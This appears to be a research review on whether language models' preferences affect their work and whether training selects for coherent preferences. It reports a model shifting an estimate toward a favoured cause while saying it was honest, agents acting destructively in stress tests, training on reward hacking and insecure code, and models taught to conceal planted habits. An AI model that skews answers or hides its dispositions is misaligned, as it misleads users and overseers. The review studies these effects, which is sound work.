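Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, focused on performance. They tested seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They first had each model choose between outcomes in four areas: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals, and adopting government policies. They fitted utilities to these choices using Mazeika and colleagues' method, and the utilities predicted 94 percent of the choices left out of the fitting. Developers presumably never intended some of the resulting rankings. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the experiments, the models valued saving atheists and Muslims more than saving Christians.

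Each model then wrote essays, grant proposal summaries, technical incident reports, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's work won. For each task, the model wrote one version for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and one for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which version was better without knowing the promised outcomes.

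Excluding ties, the version written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the 8,400 comparisons (95 percent confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage.

The prospect of a preferred outcome did not improve the models' work over the ordinary prompt. This could have happened because the judges could not detect better work, or because the models were already doing their best. Zhou and Ackerman tested both explanations by adding a plea for effort to the prompt. The resulting work won 76.8 percent of the time against work from the ordinary prompt, with a reliable advantage in 25 of the 28 combinations. Telling a model that it was "world-class" instead of "skilled" produced a win rate of 61.2 percent.

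If quality follows a bell curve with the same spread in both conditions, a win rate of 76.8 percent means that the plea raised average quality by about one standard deviation. The top of the confidence interval for preferred outcomes, 53.6 percent, corresponds to about 0.13 standard deviations. So the experiment is compatible with preferences having a small effect, up to about an eighth as large as the plea's.

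The outcomes might not have been attractive enough, since three of the four areas involved saving lives and even the lower-ranked outcomes there were good. But the advantage did not grow with the difference in utility, and the prospect of saving 1,000 people produced no better work than a prompt with no outcome. Letting the models reason before writing essays did not help either.

A harder objection is that the models may not have treated the promise as real. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) distinguishes incentives that change a task's reward structure, such as a penalty subtracted from an agent's result, from statements that only repeat an objective the agent already has. The statements had little effect. A sponsor's promise in a prompt is also only text, and nothing happens to the model or the world if its essay wins. The experiment cannot distinguish a model that doesn't care about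 the promised outcome from one that doesn't believe the promise.

Stated consequences did sometimes affect the models' work, however. When the sponsor promised to fund something harmful, the models' work won only 40.5 percent of comparisons with work for which the prompt promised nothing, even after the researchers removed outright refusals. This fits the argument about idle traits, because developers had probably trained the models to avoid the harmful causes the researchers chose, so training had probably scored consequences of this kind. The evidence is only suggestive, since the models may have been partly refusing the request, which need not involve weighing outcomes.

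### Preferences that change the answer itself

A preference might affect what a model writes even if it doesn't make the model try harder. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet in which an estimate on one side of a threshold would send a donation to a good cause and an estimate on the other side would send it to a bad one. The prompt also asked for the most accurate estimate. Most models gave different estimates depending on which side helped the good cause.

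In one example, estimates below 40 million would help the good cause. A summary of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning shows successive estimates of 54, 52.6, 48, 41 and 36 million, along with repeated statements that it was giving an honest answer. The preference made the estimate less accurate, or at least less independent of the bet, so it affected performance here. Preferences may have mattered in this case and not in the writing competition because moving a number across a threshold takes less work than writing a better essay, and because the answer determines which cause gets the money.

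Training can correct the bias that a preference introduces into a model's estimates only if the bias affects the score. If the scorer knows the true answer, biased estimates earn less reward, so training selects against letting the preference influence the estimate but leaves the preference itself in place. If nobody knows the answer, the scorer can't tell a biased estimate from an honest mistake. Betley and colleagues point out that researchers can't detect the bias from one response and have to compare answers to prompts that differ only in what the model might favour. Preferences may therefore influence a model's work most where filters have the least information for detecting the bias.

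The researchers also found that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. This result is exploratory, and the researchers say many of the biases in their study are small. But it means we cannot conclude from the writing competition that preferences never affect effort.

### When consistent trade-offs improve the result

Medical decisions are a clearer case in which consistency itself could raise a score. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave descriptions of patients to GPT-5 (with high and minimal reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. They asked the models separately how likely each patient was to have a condition and whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision. The conditions were structural heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and crying in children.

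They then looked for the penalties that best explained each model's decisions. If *p* is the probability of illness, a diagnosis has an expected penalty of (1 − *p*) times the penalty for a false alarm, and ruling the illness out has an expected penalty of *p* times the penalty for missing it. Deferring has a fixed penalty. Suppose the penalties are 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed illness and 0.5 for deferring. A consistent decision-maker then rules the illness out when *p* is below 12.5 percent, diagnoses it when *p* is above 50 percent, and otherwise defers.

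With the best-fitting costs, this rule matched between 61 percent (Llama) and 82 percent (GPT-5 with minimal reasoning) of the models' decisions. With the costs the models reported when the researchers asked about the task in general, it matched only 24 to 58 percent. Fitting costs to decisions shows that the decisions are consistent with one rule, which is a weaker finding than predicting them from a preference measured separately. A good fit can also be too easy to get, because in some settings the models nearly always deferred, and a rule with a very low deferral cost fits that behaviour almost automatically.

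The fitted costs were not very stable. Putting the model's own probability estimate into the prompt made it more decisive, as if deferral had a higher cost. It also made the model's decisions more consistent, and GPT-5 with high reasoning then matched its fitted rule every time. Telling a model which costs to use usually moved its decisions in the right direction, but sometimes too far, too little or the wrong way. The fitted costs still had some predictive value, as the improvements expected from adopting the instructed costs had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual improvements.

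Here, too, a filter could select for consistency without measuring it. Suppose a model diagnoses an illness in a patient who has a 30 percent chance of having it and rules it out in a patient who has a 40 percent chance. Swapping the verdicts would lower the expected false alarms from 0.7 to 0.6 and the expected missed illnesses from 0.4 to 0.3. If the probabilities are accurate, the original verdicts are therefore worse, however serious each kind of mistake is. Over many patients, training on correct diagnoses would penalise this kind of inconsistency, but that alone would not penalise circular preferences about kayaks. Yamin and colleagues found inconsistency but did not train any models, so their study does not show that training corrects it.

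### Values on a questionnaire and values in a decision

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared what models say they value with the advice they choose. The researchers turned 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice about work, money, education, relationships or ethics into 15,000 multiple-choice questions. Each question offered four actions that reflected different values, such as security, achievement or benevolence. Ten models answered the questions and completed a standard questionnaire about ten basic values. A group of people did the same, and the researchers included the 47 who paid enough attention.

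The models' questionnaire scores had an average correlation of only 0.32 with the values expressed in their choices, compared with 0.41 for people. Each correlation compares only ten values, so it has to reach about 0.63 to differ significantly from zero. The study therefore provides little evidence that declared values predict decisions, but it cannot rule out a moderate relationship.

A poor measure of values could also produce a weak correlation. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* criticises earlier studies of self-reports for using broad personality traits, which predict specific behaviour weakly even in people, and for asking about traits in a different context from the behaviour. The questionnaire used by Huang and colleagues has a similar problem, since a model might value achievement in general and still advise an exhausted student to take a break. *Jointly Modeling Preferences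 and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) matched questions to behaviour more closely, using models' answers about payoffs to predict their choices in the final round of games, but still found gaps between the predictions and the choices. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the model's own payoff, while the errors for other outcomes varied by game and model.

The ten models' choices on the Reddit questions were almost identical, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair of models. Selection needs variation, so a customer choosing among these models could hardly select one for the values expressed in its advice. Strong selection in the past could have left this little variation, but similar training data could also have produced it without any selection.

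Huang and colleagues measured whether models could identify the action that fit an assigned value, which is the closest they came to testing whether values improve performance on ordinary tasks. Models were correct 88.7 percent of the time on average, but somewhat less often when the prompt told them to act as a person who held the value. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell by 3.9 percentage points on average. So a model can identify the choice a value favours and still not make that choice when playing someone who holds the value.

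### A preference that researchers can alter from inside

None of these experiments changed a preference directly. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* by looking for preferences in a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing text. They had two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, choose between tasks, and fitted a utility to each task. They then trained a simple formula to estimate a task's utility from the activations. On new tasks, its estimates correlated with the utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. They call the formula's list of weights the *preference vector*.

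To test whether the vector affected choices, the researchers added it to Gemma's activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. Depending on the direction and strength of the change, the chance that Gemma chose the first task ranged from about 1 percent to about 99 percent. A random vector of the same size had no effect. The preference therefore has an internal representation, and altering it changes what Gemma chooses. The researchers did not report whether altering it also changes how well Gemma does the chosen task.

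Gemma's preferences depended on its persona. When a prompt told it to play an evil character, its rankings became slightly opposed to those of its usual assistant persona, with a correlation of −0.15. But the formula trained on the assistant still predicted some of the evil character's preferences, with a correlation of 0.24, and the same vector steered the choices of all six other personas in the steering tests. The personas appear to share part of the process for evaluating tasks, even though they favour different ones. If so, training the assistant in a way that changes this process could also alter personas that the training never scored.

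This makes an AI version of the widowbird experiment possible. For example, researchers could give a model a long design job and push its preference towards one design throughout, or towards one design for the first half and the other for the second. If the model with the steady preference finished more often, consistency would have helped. But the vector also distinguishes true statements from false ones, and changing it can make a model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Researchers would need to compare steady and alternating changes of equal strength, in case the changes themselves lowered the quality of the work.

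### Long and unsupervised work

The strongest null results concern short pieces of writing with a promised reward. Preferences have more opportunities to matter when an agent decides what to do next. Wang and colleagues let models choose between shorter and longer versions of a task. The models chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, such as converting Roman numerals, than for creative ones, such as inventing metaphors, and this difference was larger in more capable models. An agent that had to check thousands of records might stop early, and a scorer who noticed the missing checks would mark it down. Training would then select against acting on the aversion to tedium, or against the aversion itself.

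Tests made up of separate questions may also be a poor guide to such work. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that the gap between models' moral judgments and their behaviour widens sharply when they act as autonomous agents. In stress tests, models that had scored well on moral questions sometimes acted destructively when their goals conflicted. The stress tests do not show that coherent preferences drove this behaviour.

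If an unsupervised agent follows its preferences in ways that no user, test or regulator discovers, those preferences affect the world but not which models developers keep. An automatic test at the end of a long programming job could detect the effects of an agent's preferences, but none of the studies of advice, essays and diagnoses varied the coherence of an agent's preferences in such a job.

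## Training experiments in which unrewarded traits change

Researchers can test how training for one ability affects a model's other traits by training a model and measuring what changes besides the behaviour they reward. They have done this mostly with game-playing agents and with language models that learn a narrow kind of misconduct. Fewer experiments have studied coherence, and none settles whether coherence improves performance.

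### Two goals that earn the same reward

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, dodges obstacles and monsters, and collects a coin. Only the coin earned points, and during training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

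An agent that heads for the coin and an agent that heads right earn the same points on every training level, so the reward could not favour either goal. Likewise, selection could not favour aiming at flies over aiming at dark specks in Fodor's frog. When rewards are equal, the goal an agent acquires depends on which one its network learns more easily. In a maze game from the same study, researchers trained agents to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made them choose between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, although their training had not rewarded colour over shape.

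Agents pursued the coin much more reliably when only 2 percent of their training levels had randomly placed coins. If running to the end misses the coin on half of these levels, heading right loses 0.02 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.1 points per level on average, or 1 percent of the possible reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the CoinRun result and found that agents learned to collect coins anywhere after training with coins spread over the last fifth of the level. Agents in mazes needed more varied training. When Langosco and colleagues placed the goal, a piece of cheese, at random within a corner region, agents kept using the location as a guide until the region was quite large.

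A model can avoid circular trades by having a single ranking of its options or by remembering which ones it has turned down. A few training tasks in which memory fails might be enough to favour the ranking.

In another of these games, agents kept a habit from training after it stopped being useful. They earned points only for opening chests, which required keys, and training levels had twice as many chests as keys. On new levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, though the extra keys earned them nothing. Training had selected for collecting keys because it caused success. Similarly, if consistent preferences helped a model finish long jobs, the model might keep them in situations where they make no difference.

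### Learning different traits from the same answers

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on short mathematics problems with correct answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model learned both habits and used them in ordinary conversation too. They then repeated the training with the same answers but added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to the start of each example. When they tested this model without the instruction, it almost never spoke Spanish but still often used capitals. Training with an instruction about capitals instead produced a model that spoke Spanish in ordinary type.

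Another experiment used training data in which half the answers were in Spanish and half in French. When the model was trained without an instruction, it answered in Spanish about 60 percent of the time. When the Spanish instruction was added to only the Spanish half, the model reliably answered in French.

The researchers suggest that the instruction works by making the trait less surprising. Fine-tuning has little to change if the example answers are already probable. Suppose the choice between Spanish and English is a single step, and the model gives Spanish a probability *p*. The loss is −ln *p*, and its slope with respect to the log-odds of Spanish is −(1 − *p*), so the push towards Spanish has size 1 − *p*. If *p* is 1 percent, the push is 0.99. If the instruction raises *p* to 99 percent, the push falls to 0.01. The push towards capitals stays the same, but the trait's effect on the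 loss in the gradient-descent formula almost disappears.

To test the explanation, Tan and colleagues first taught a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, that a character called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. "You are Bob" then worked about as well as the direct instruction to speak Spanish. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect than the direct instruction about capitals, and the researchers do not explain why.

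This is close to Sober's test by manipulation, but it changes the conditions of selection instead of the trait. The instruction is like replacing all the holes in his toy with large ones, so that being small no longer helps. When the instruction makes every version of the model speak Spanish, a version that would do so without being told has no advantage. If the habit then fails to develop, that advantage was responsible for the habit in training without the instruction. The manipulation is imperfect because the Spanish instruction also made GPT-4.1, though not Qwen, use capitals less often.

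### Misconduct that appears in no training example

Every training answer used Spanish and capitals, so the loss depended on both. In *emergent misalignment*, by contrast, a model acquires a trait that its training examples don't show. Jan Betley and others reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also became more likely to promote anti-human views in conversations unrelated to programming.

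Tan and colleagues reproduced this effect and a similar one from training on examples of *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score without doing what the scorer meant to reward. For each, they also trained on a control dataset of very similar examples without misconduct, which produced no emergent misalignment. The misconduct in the examples therefore caused the misalignment, rather than fine-tuning itself.

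They then found the effect in data that contained nothing obviously harmful. The examples were answers to questions about taste in music, art and literature. Answers expressing unpopular tastes, such as a love of solos on an out-of-tune recorder, produced misalignment, but answers expressing popular tastes did not.

Starting the training examples with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced misalignment in all three cases, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. For insecure code, a more specific prompt about subtle errors in the model's code also worked. A placebo prompt with similar wording but no mention of errors did not, so the effect depends on what the prompt describes. Tan and colleagues think this explains an earlier finding that insecure code causes less misalignment when the training data present it as educational. Some later prompts about code security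 could still bring out misaligned answers from models trained with these prompts.

Emergent misalignment is also uneven, and the model's state before training helps predict where it appears. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) used a model's activations on particular questions before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards. The paper also tested different training schedules, but found no strong case of a model that fit the training data as well and stayed better aligned. This is what we would expect if the spread depends on how the model already represents the trained and untrained behaviours. Overlap plays that role in the gradient-descent formula.

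Fine-tuning on harmless data can also change a model, for instance by weakening its refusals. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) separates this effect from that of harmful advice by keeping the training set at 6,000 examples and varying only the share that contain harmful advice. Its baseline is the same model fine-tuned only on correct advice.

All the experiments by Tan and colleagues trained models to imitate examples, so they do not show whether the same things happen in reinforcement learning. Tan and colleagues do cite work by Ariana Azarbal and others in which similar prompts reduced cheating on badly specified rewards.

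### Traits carried by unrelated data

The clearest case of an unscored trait changing in training is *subliminal learning*, which Alex Cloud and others described in 2025. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the design, researchers prompt a "teacher" model to have some trait, such as an obsession with cats, and ask it to continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tune a "student" model on the numbers, which contain no mention of cats. The student sometimes acquires the obsession anyway, and can even begin an answer with "Purrfect!". Cloud and others found the effect in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models and Qwen2.5-7B.

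The gradient-descent formula suggests how this could happen. Suppose the teacher is the same model as the student except for a small difference in weights, δ. Let J list how much each output depends on each weight, so that the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jδ. If the student learns to copy the teacher's outputs and the loss is half the squared error, one step changes its weights by

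Δθ = ηJᵀJδ

The dot product of this step with δ is η|Jδ|², which is never negative. So copying moves the student's weights in the teacher's direction, whatever the outputs are about. An individual trait can still move away from the teacher's, because the step does not follow δ exactly. A prompted teacher has the same weights as the student, so this argument applies only if a small weight change would have much the same effect as the prompt.

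*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a common method that trains a small addition to a model's weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. If this is right, the effect may not occur when developers train all of a model's weights.

### Whether these results carry over to coherence

The explanations above are not specific to misconduct, so training that scores something else probably changes coherence too. They don't establish the direction or size of the change, which depend on which weights coherence shares with the scored trait. A single answer can be malicious, and examples of one kind of malice may make other kinds more likely. But circularity appears only across several answers, so training examples need not contain anything that resembles consistency or inconsistency.

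Research on emergent misalignment often uses the word "coherence", but usually to mean only that a single response makes sense. Researchers count only answers that pass a check for this. Because fine-tuning can change how many responses pass, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) recalculated its results using only questions that counted both before and after training, and the results hardly changed.

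*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) uses a definition closer to consistent preferences. A model is incoherent on a question if its separate answers to it cannot all be accepted together. A model that always says it has no preference counts as consistent. Leading models scored highly, but models narrowly fine-tuned for misconduct often contradicted themselves. A high rate of malicious answers therefore does not show that a model has a stable malicious goal. The results also suggest that narrow training can lower coherence as a side effect.

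### Coherence before and after fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues could not tell which preferences came from later training because they had no access to pretrained base models. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, compared five Llama base models with the five chat or instruct versions that Meta made from them. The models made 60,000 choices in total between gambles, such as a 7/24 chance of $5.00 and an 8/24 chance of $4.75.

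They used two standards of transitivity for models whose answers vary. Under the first, a model that picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, must also pick A over C at least half the time. The second requires the answers to look as if the model drew a consistent ranking at random for each choice. A model that picks A over B in 90 percent of attempts, B over C in 90 percent, and A over C in 60 percent meets the first standard but fails the second. At least 80 percent of its rankings would have to put A above B and B above C, so it would have to pick A over C at least 80 percent of the time.

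In 600 tests, the researchers found substantial evidence of a violation 11 times. All 11 were in the chat and instruct versions, and seven were in Llama 3 8B Instruct. They suspect that fine-tuning contributed but could not establish the cause.

This is weak evidence that post-training makes models less coherent. The researchers combined the two orders in which each pair could appear, so a base model that always answered "Gamble 1" would pass both standards because it had no preferences that could contradict each other.

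The same caution applies to *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023), which found stronger decoy and certainty effects in instruction-tuned models. In the decoy effect, adding an inferior option changes the choice between the other two. In the certainty effect, a sure outcome gets more weight than expected utility allows. A model that picks at random shows neither effect. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) swapped instruction data between models to find the origin of such biases, and attributed them mainly to pretraining.

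Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, come closer to separating coherence from competence, although this was not their aim. They wanted to give models hidden habits, such as promoting themselves, by training them on invented documents. They trained one group of finished assistants directly on the documents. For the other group, they trained the pretrained version of the model and then added the resulting change in weights to the finished assistant, a method they call grafting.

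They measured *decisiveness* on the 500 outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues used. If P is the fitted probability that a model prefers one outcome to another, decisiveness is the average of |2P − 1|, written as a percentage. Before the training, Llama-3.3-70B scored 84.8, which means that it picked its favoured option 92 percent of the time on average. The ordinary method reduced the score to 41.6 (71 percent of the time), while grafting reduced it only to 73.3 (87 percent). Yet the two groups had almost the same average score on tests of science, general knowledge, instruction following and tool use (72.7 and 72.8, compared with 78.6 before the training).

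The table gives the advantage of grafted models over the others after the initial training and after a further stage that taught the models to hide their habits.

| Model and stage | Decisiveness | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, initial training | +31.6 | +0.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, initial training | +11.2 | +2.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, after concealment | +11.9 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, after concealment | +7.4 | −1.7 |

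If decisiveness strongly improved these capability scores, the largest gain in decisiveness should have visibly raised them. But there were only four models of each kind, one for each habit, so the 0.1-point difference for Llama has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −1.6 to 1.8, and a modest benefit is still possible.

The groups also differed in other ways that could have hidden a benefit. Models with ordinary training showed their new habits more strongly and were more likely to treat invented companies and people as real. Decisiveness is an imperfect measure of coherence, because it falls whether a model becomes indifferent or its preferences become erratic or circular. These benchmarks also consist mostly of short, separate tasks, where consistent preferences can't help much.

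Measuring a trait only at the start and end of training may also miss changes in between. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) followed a trait that the reward apparently did not score, a tendency towards strategies that serve almost any goal, such as gaining resources, through the public checkpoints of OLMo 3. The trait became more common early in post-training, then fell to 22 percent of 76 tasks at step 800 of reinforcement learning, 17 percent at step 1,375 and 12 percent in the final release, which was below its level after supervised fine-tuning. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) found that habits from the supervised stage of another open model, Tülu 3, generally persisted through later training, though some became stronger and others weaker with no clear pattern. Researchers who want to know when coherence changes should therefore test many checkpoints.

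Training for success can make a model's choices more orderly within the setting where it trains. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) describes post-training a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, under six different harnesses (the software through which an agent observes and acts). Task success rose under each. The values the model gave to its possible actions also moved towards the best values for that harness, and the error fell by 69 to 90 percent, even on tasks it had not trained on. But these preferences were specific to the harness. Critics of the coherence arguments predicted that selection could have this result, leaving a model with a separate set of preferences for each kind of job.

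### Training consistent choice directly

*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct attempt to train coherence. Six small models estimated the probability of an event, such as a student dropping out, and then decided whether to intervene. In one case, unnecessary support costs 100 and failing to prevent a dropout costs 1,000, so intervening is the better choice whenever the probability exceeds 100/1,100, or about 9 percent. A model that estimates a 30 percent chance and does nothing contradicts itself, because by its own estimate the expected cost is 300 for doing nothing and 70 for intervening.

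Before fine-tuning, the models contradicted their own estimates in a quarter to a half of decisions when they answered without reasoning first. The researchers fine-tuned each model on its own earlier estimates and the decisions those estimates implied. They never used the real outcomes as training targets, so they trained the models to be consistent without giving them new facts about the cases.

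The training reduced contradictions in every model. In five of the six, the error rate on subjects left out of training was within 3 percentage points of the rate on familiar ones. The models did worse on new ways of describing the costs. When the researchers left out a whole class of descriptions, such as betting and trading, models that answered directly still contradicted themselves in 16 to 43 percent of decisions. Training that included written reasoning reduced the error rate to below 2 percent for three models, but only on familiar descriptions.

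In one version of the experiment, models that also learned to notice when a cost was missing applied the costs less well in cases where nothing was missing. Consistency therefore conflicted with one other specific skill, but the main results do not include general benchmarks. Because the datasets record what actually happened in each case, researchers could add up the real costs of each model's decisions before and after training to see whether consistency improved results on this task.

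Researchers can also train a model to have particular preferences. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports fine-tuning an open model to follow a chosen utility function, after which its choices closely matched the intended tolerance for risk. However, no experiment appears to have changed how consistent a model's preferences are while holding its competence fixed, and then compared its scores on other work.

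### The missing experiment

One could train copies of the same model on two sets of preferences that differ only in whether they fit a single ranking. Both sets would use the same 499 outcomes of similar value, shuffled into a random order. In the first set, the line, the model learns to choose whichever of two outcomes comes earlier, so the preferences fit a ranking. In the second, the ring, the order closes into a circle and each outcome beats the 249 that follow it, which creates many cycles. Both sets contain the same 124,251 questions with one definite answer to each, and only about a quarter of the answers differ.

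The ring makes about 25 percent of triples circular, which is the most that definite answers to these questions can produce. Random answers give almost the same rate, so the researchers would have to repeat questions to check that a model had learned the ring. They should also train a third set of copies on the model's own original answers, to measure the effect of fine-tuning itself.

The random order makes the line and the ring equally foreign to the model's original preferences. If the line simply followed the model's existing ranking, the ring would have to reverse the model's strongest preferences. Lower scores might come from that reversal, since training on unusual tastes was enough to cause emergent misalignment.

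The researchers would next have to check that the difference extends beyond the 499 outcomes, for instance to choices between program designs. If it does, they could compare the copies' scores on short questions and on long jobs in which several decisions share one budget. If the line copies scored higher on the long jobs, rewarding those jobs would select for consistency. If the copies scored the same on short questions, training on those questions would at most carry consistency along.

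The other half of the experiment would change competence and hold consistency fixed. One copy of a model would train on programming while researchers tracked its preference cycles. A second copy would do the same training with a penalty for any change in its answers to the preference questions. If both became equally good programmers but only the first became more consistent, the gain in consistency was a by-product. If the second became a worse programmer than the first, consistency may have been helping, or the penalty may have blocked changes that programming needed for other reasons. A third copy, with an equally strong penalty for changing its answers to unrelated questions, would help distinguish these explanations.

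A test that needs fewer resources would use inoculation prompting. Researchers could train a model on long jobs with and without an instruction to keep to one ranking throughout. If consistency helps on those jobs, ordinary training should make it a habit, and that habit should be weaker in the model trained with the instruction when researchers later test both versions without it.

Any of these comparisons would need many training runs. Average capability scores varied by about one point between the Llama models that Nutter and colleagues trained. With that much variation, researchers would need about 16 runs of each version for an 80 percent chance of detecting a one-point difference. Detecting a quarter-point difference would take about 250 runs of each, even though gradient descent can respond to effects that small.
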